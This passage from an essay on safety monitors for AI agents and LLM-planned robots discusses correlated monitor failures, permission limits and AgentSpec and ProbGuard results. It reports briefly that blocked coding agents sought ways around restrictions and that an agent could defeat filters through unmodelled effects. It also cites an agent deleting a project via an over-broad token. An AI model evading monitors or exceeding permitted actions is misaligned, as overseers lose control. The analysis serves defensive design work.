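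Robot monitors also rely on an agreed definition of harm. Mirto and colleagues note that goals like "act helpfully" and "use tools safely" are incomplete and depend on context, whereas classical testing expects explicit requirements. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that nobody can list in advance all the ways such an agent might fail, and concludes that no single layer of enforcement is enough. Several layers would help, but someone still has to specify what each one should forbid.

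A third assumption is that the monitored system won't try to evade the monitor. This holds for mechanical faults such as a worn brake, but blocked coding agents have looked for ways around restrictions. The difference matters most for ProbGuard and conformal thresholds, which learn from past behavior. Simplex and safety filters are less vulnerable because their guarantees cover any action the untrusted controller might take. An agent could still defeat them by finding an effect that their model of the world leaves out.

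Finally, failures may be correlated, though engineers often hope they are independent. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second misses half of whatever the first misses, 5% do. Correlated failures are likely when both monitors run on the same language model, or when a monitor shares a model with the agent, since a message that misleads one may mislead the other. A thousand copies of an agent can also make the same mistake on the same day. Robot fleets that share software have this problem too, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

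### The case for simple limits

Someone who prefers simpler methods could reply that permission limits and deterministic checks need none of these assumptions. If PocketOS's token had covered only web domains, Railway's servers would have refused the deletion without having to measure anything uncertain, define harm in general or predict what the agent would do next. The refusal would not have depended on the agent understanding the restriction, or on a second language model that could make the same mistakes.

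This reply is partly convincing. A cap on orders would also have limited Knight Capital's losses, even if nobody knew why its router had gone wrong. But a simple limit still has to cover every route to the action, which is Ferrando's first condition, and someone has to set it correctly. PocketOS's founder, for example, didn't know that the token allowed deletions. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, and they don't prevent harm done through permitted actions, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

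Nobody seems to know how much harm falls into that last group. Researchers could estimate it roughly from collections of incidents, such as Cyera's 188 cases, by counting the incidents that a narrower permission, a spending cap or a delay would have stopped. If these limits would have stopped most of them, companies should probably fix their permissions before they buy a more sophisticated monitor.

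### Robots that a language model plans for

A robot that gets its plans from a language model needs both kinds of check. For example, it needs a distance sensor to keep its arm away from a person's face and a rule about laptops to keep it from pouring water over one, because neither check covers the other hazard. The model's own refusals aren't enough either. Qin and colleagues cite a benchmark of household tasks in which the most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous ones.

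AgentSpec's rules did much better in a simulated household. One rule allows the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. The robot carried out between 0% and 79% of hazardous tasks without the rules, depending on the category, and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. As with the coding agent, Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules specifically for the hazards they tested.

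ProbGuard's results show how much the response to an alarm matters. At a threshold of 0.9, it either stopped the household robot or added a warning to the language model's instructions:

| Response to an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the robot | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the language model | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the robot prevented more harm than warning the model, but about 87% of the stopping runs ended safely without completing the task. Warnings kept most of the robot's usefulness, but they work only if the language model acts on them. A designer could warn the model about a possible spill and stop the robot for a possible fire.

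Checks on the plan also can't catch changes that happen during a movement. When Qin and colleagues simulated such changes, their monitor reduced how often the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and recovery succeeded in 90.7% of trials.

The two kinds of check also need a shared procedure for stopping the robot. Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a pan of hot oil when a rule check finds that nobody authorized the task. Cutting the power could spill the oil. The rule check can trigger the stop, but a trusted motion controller should control how the robot stops, perhaps by setting the pan down on the nearest clear surface first.
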